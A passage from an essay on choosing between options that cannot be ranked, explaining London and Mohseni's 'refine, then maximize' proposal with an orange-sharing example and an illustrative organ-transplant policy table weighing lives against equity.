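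This rule makes most sense for an agent that keeps records, as a transplant authority does. It helps less when several agents act separately, because one may trade away P+ and another may accept P. Even where the rule works, avoiding losses from trades is a modest achievement. An agent that gave all its weight to lives and none to equity would also avoid such losses, while ignoring one of the two values it was supposed to serve.

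### Looking for a better option

A person who can't rank two options may do better to look more closely at them than to argue about weights. London and Mohseni express this idea mathematically. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. If they think only about dividing it, whatever one gains, the other loses. Then they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If neither cares at all about the other's part, each can get twice as much of what they want as they would from half an orange.

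In their model, an agent "refines" an option by splitting it into more specific versions and choosing between them. Before refining, it values the option at the average of what it expects to find. Afterwards it can take the best version instead. If the versions are worth u₁ and u₂, and the first has probability q, then

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂,

and the left side is strictly larger whenever the two versions differ in value (and both are possible). So if refining is free, and the agent thinks the versions might differ, it can expect to gain. If each refinement has a cost and the gains shrink over time, it should stop once the expected gain is less than the cost.

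This result assumes a single utility, but London and Mohseni extend the idea to separate values. Suppose policy P turns out to cover two versions:

| | Share of P | Lives | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1/4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Second version | 3/4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| P as a whole | | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The first version beats Q, which has 0.5 on lives and 0.7 on equity, and it also beats the second version on both values. The policymakers can choose it whatever weights they prefer, and even if they think it wrong to put a price on a life. (These numbers, unlike the orange, are not from the paper.)

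London and Mohseni prove that refining will reveal such an option with positive probability, provided that the agent's expectations allow for a range of results in which one exists. This condition comes close to assuming that such an option is possible, and the positive probability could be as low as one in a million. London and Mohseni call the condition mild, and it may be, but a committee can't use it to decide how long to keep looking.

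The agent must also be able to choose between the versions. If the good version of P were the one in which few people happened to fall ill in remote areas, knowing about it wouldn't help. The composite liver score is a better example of what refining can achieve. Its designers increased travel only for the most urgent candidates and reduced it for the rest, rather than choosing longer or shorter journeys for everyone. In the simulation, there were fewer deaths and less travel overall.

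London and Mohseni sum up their advice as "refine, then maximize". Refining is sound advice for anyone still considering poor options. But once a committee has found the real Pareto front, further refining cannot produce a policy that is best on both values. If the remaining policies are unranked, the committee also has nothing to maximize.
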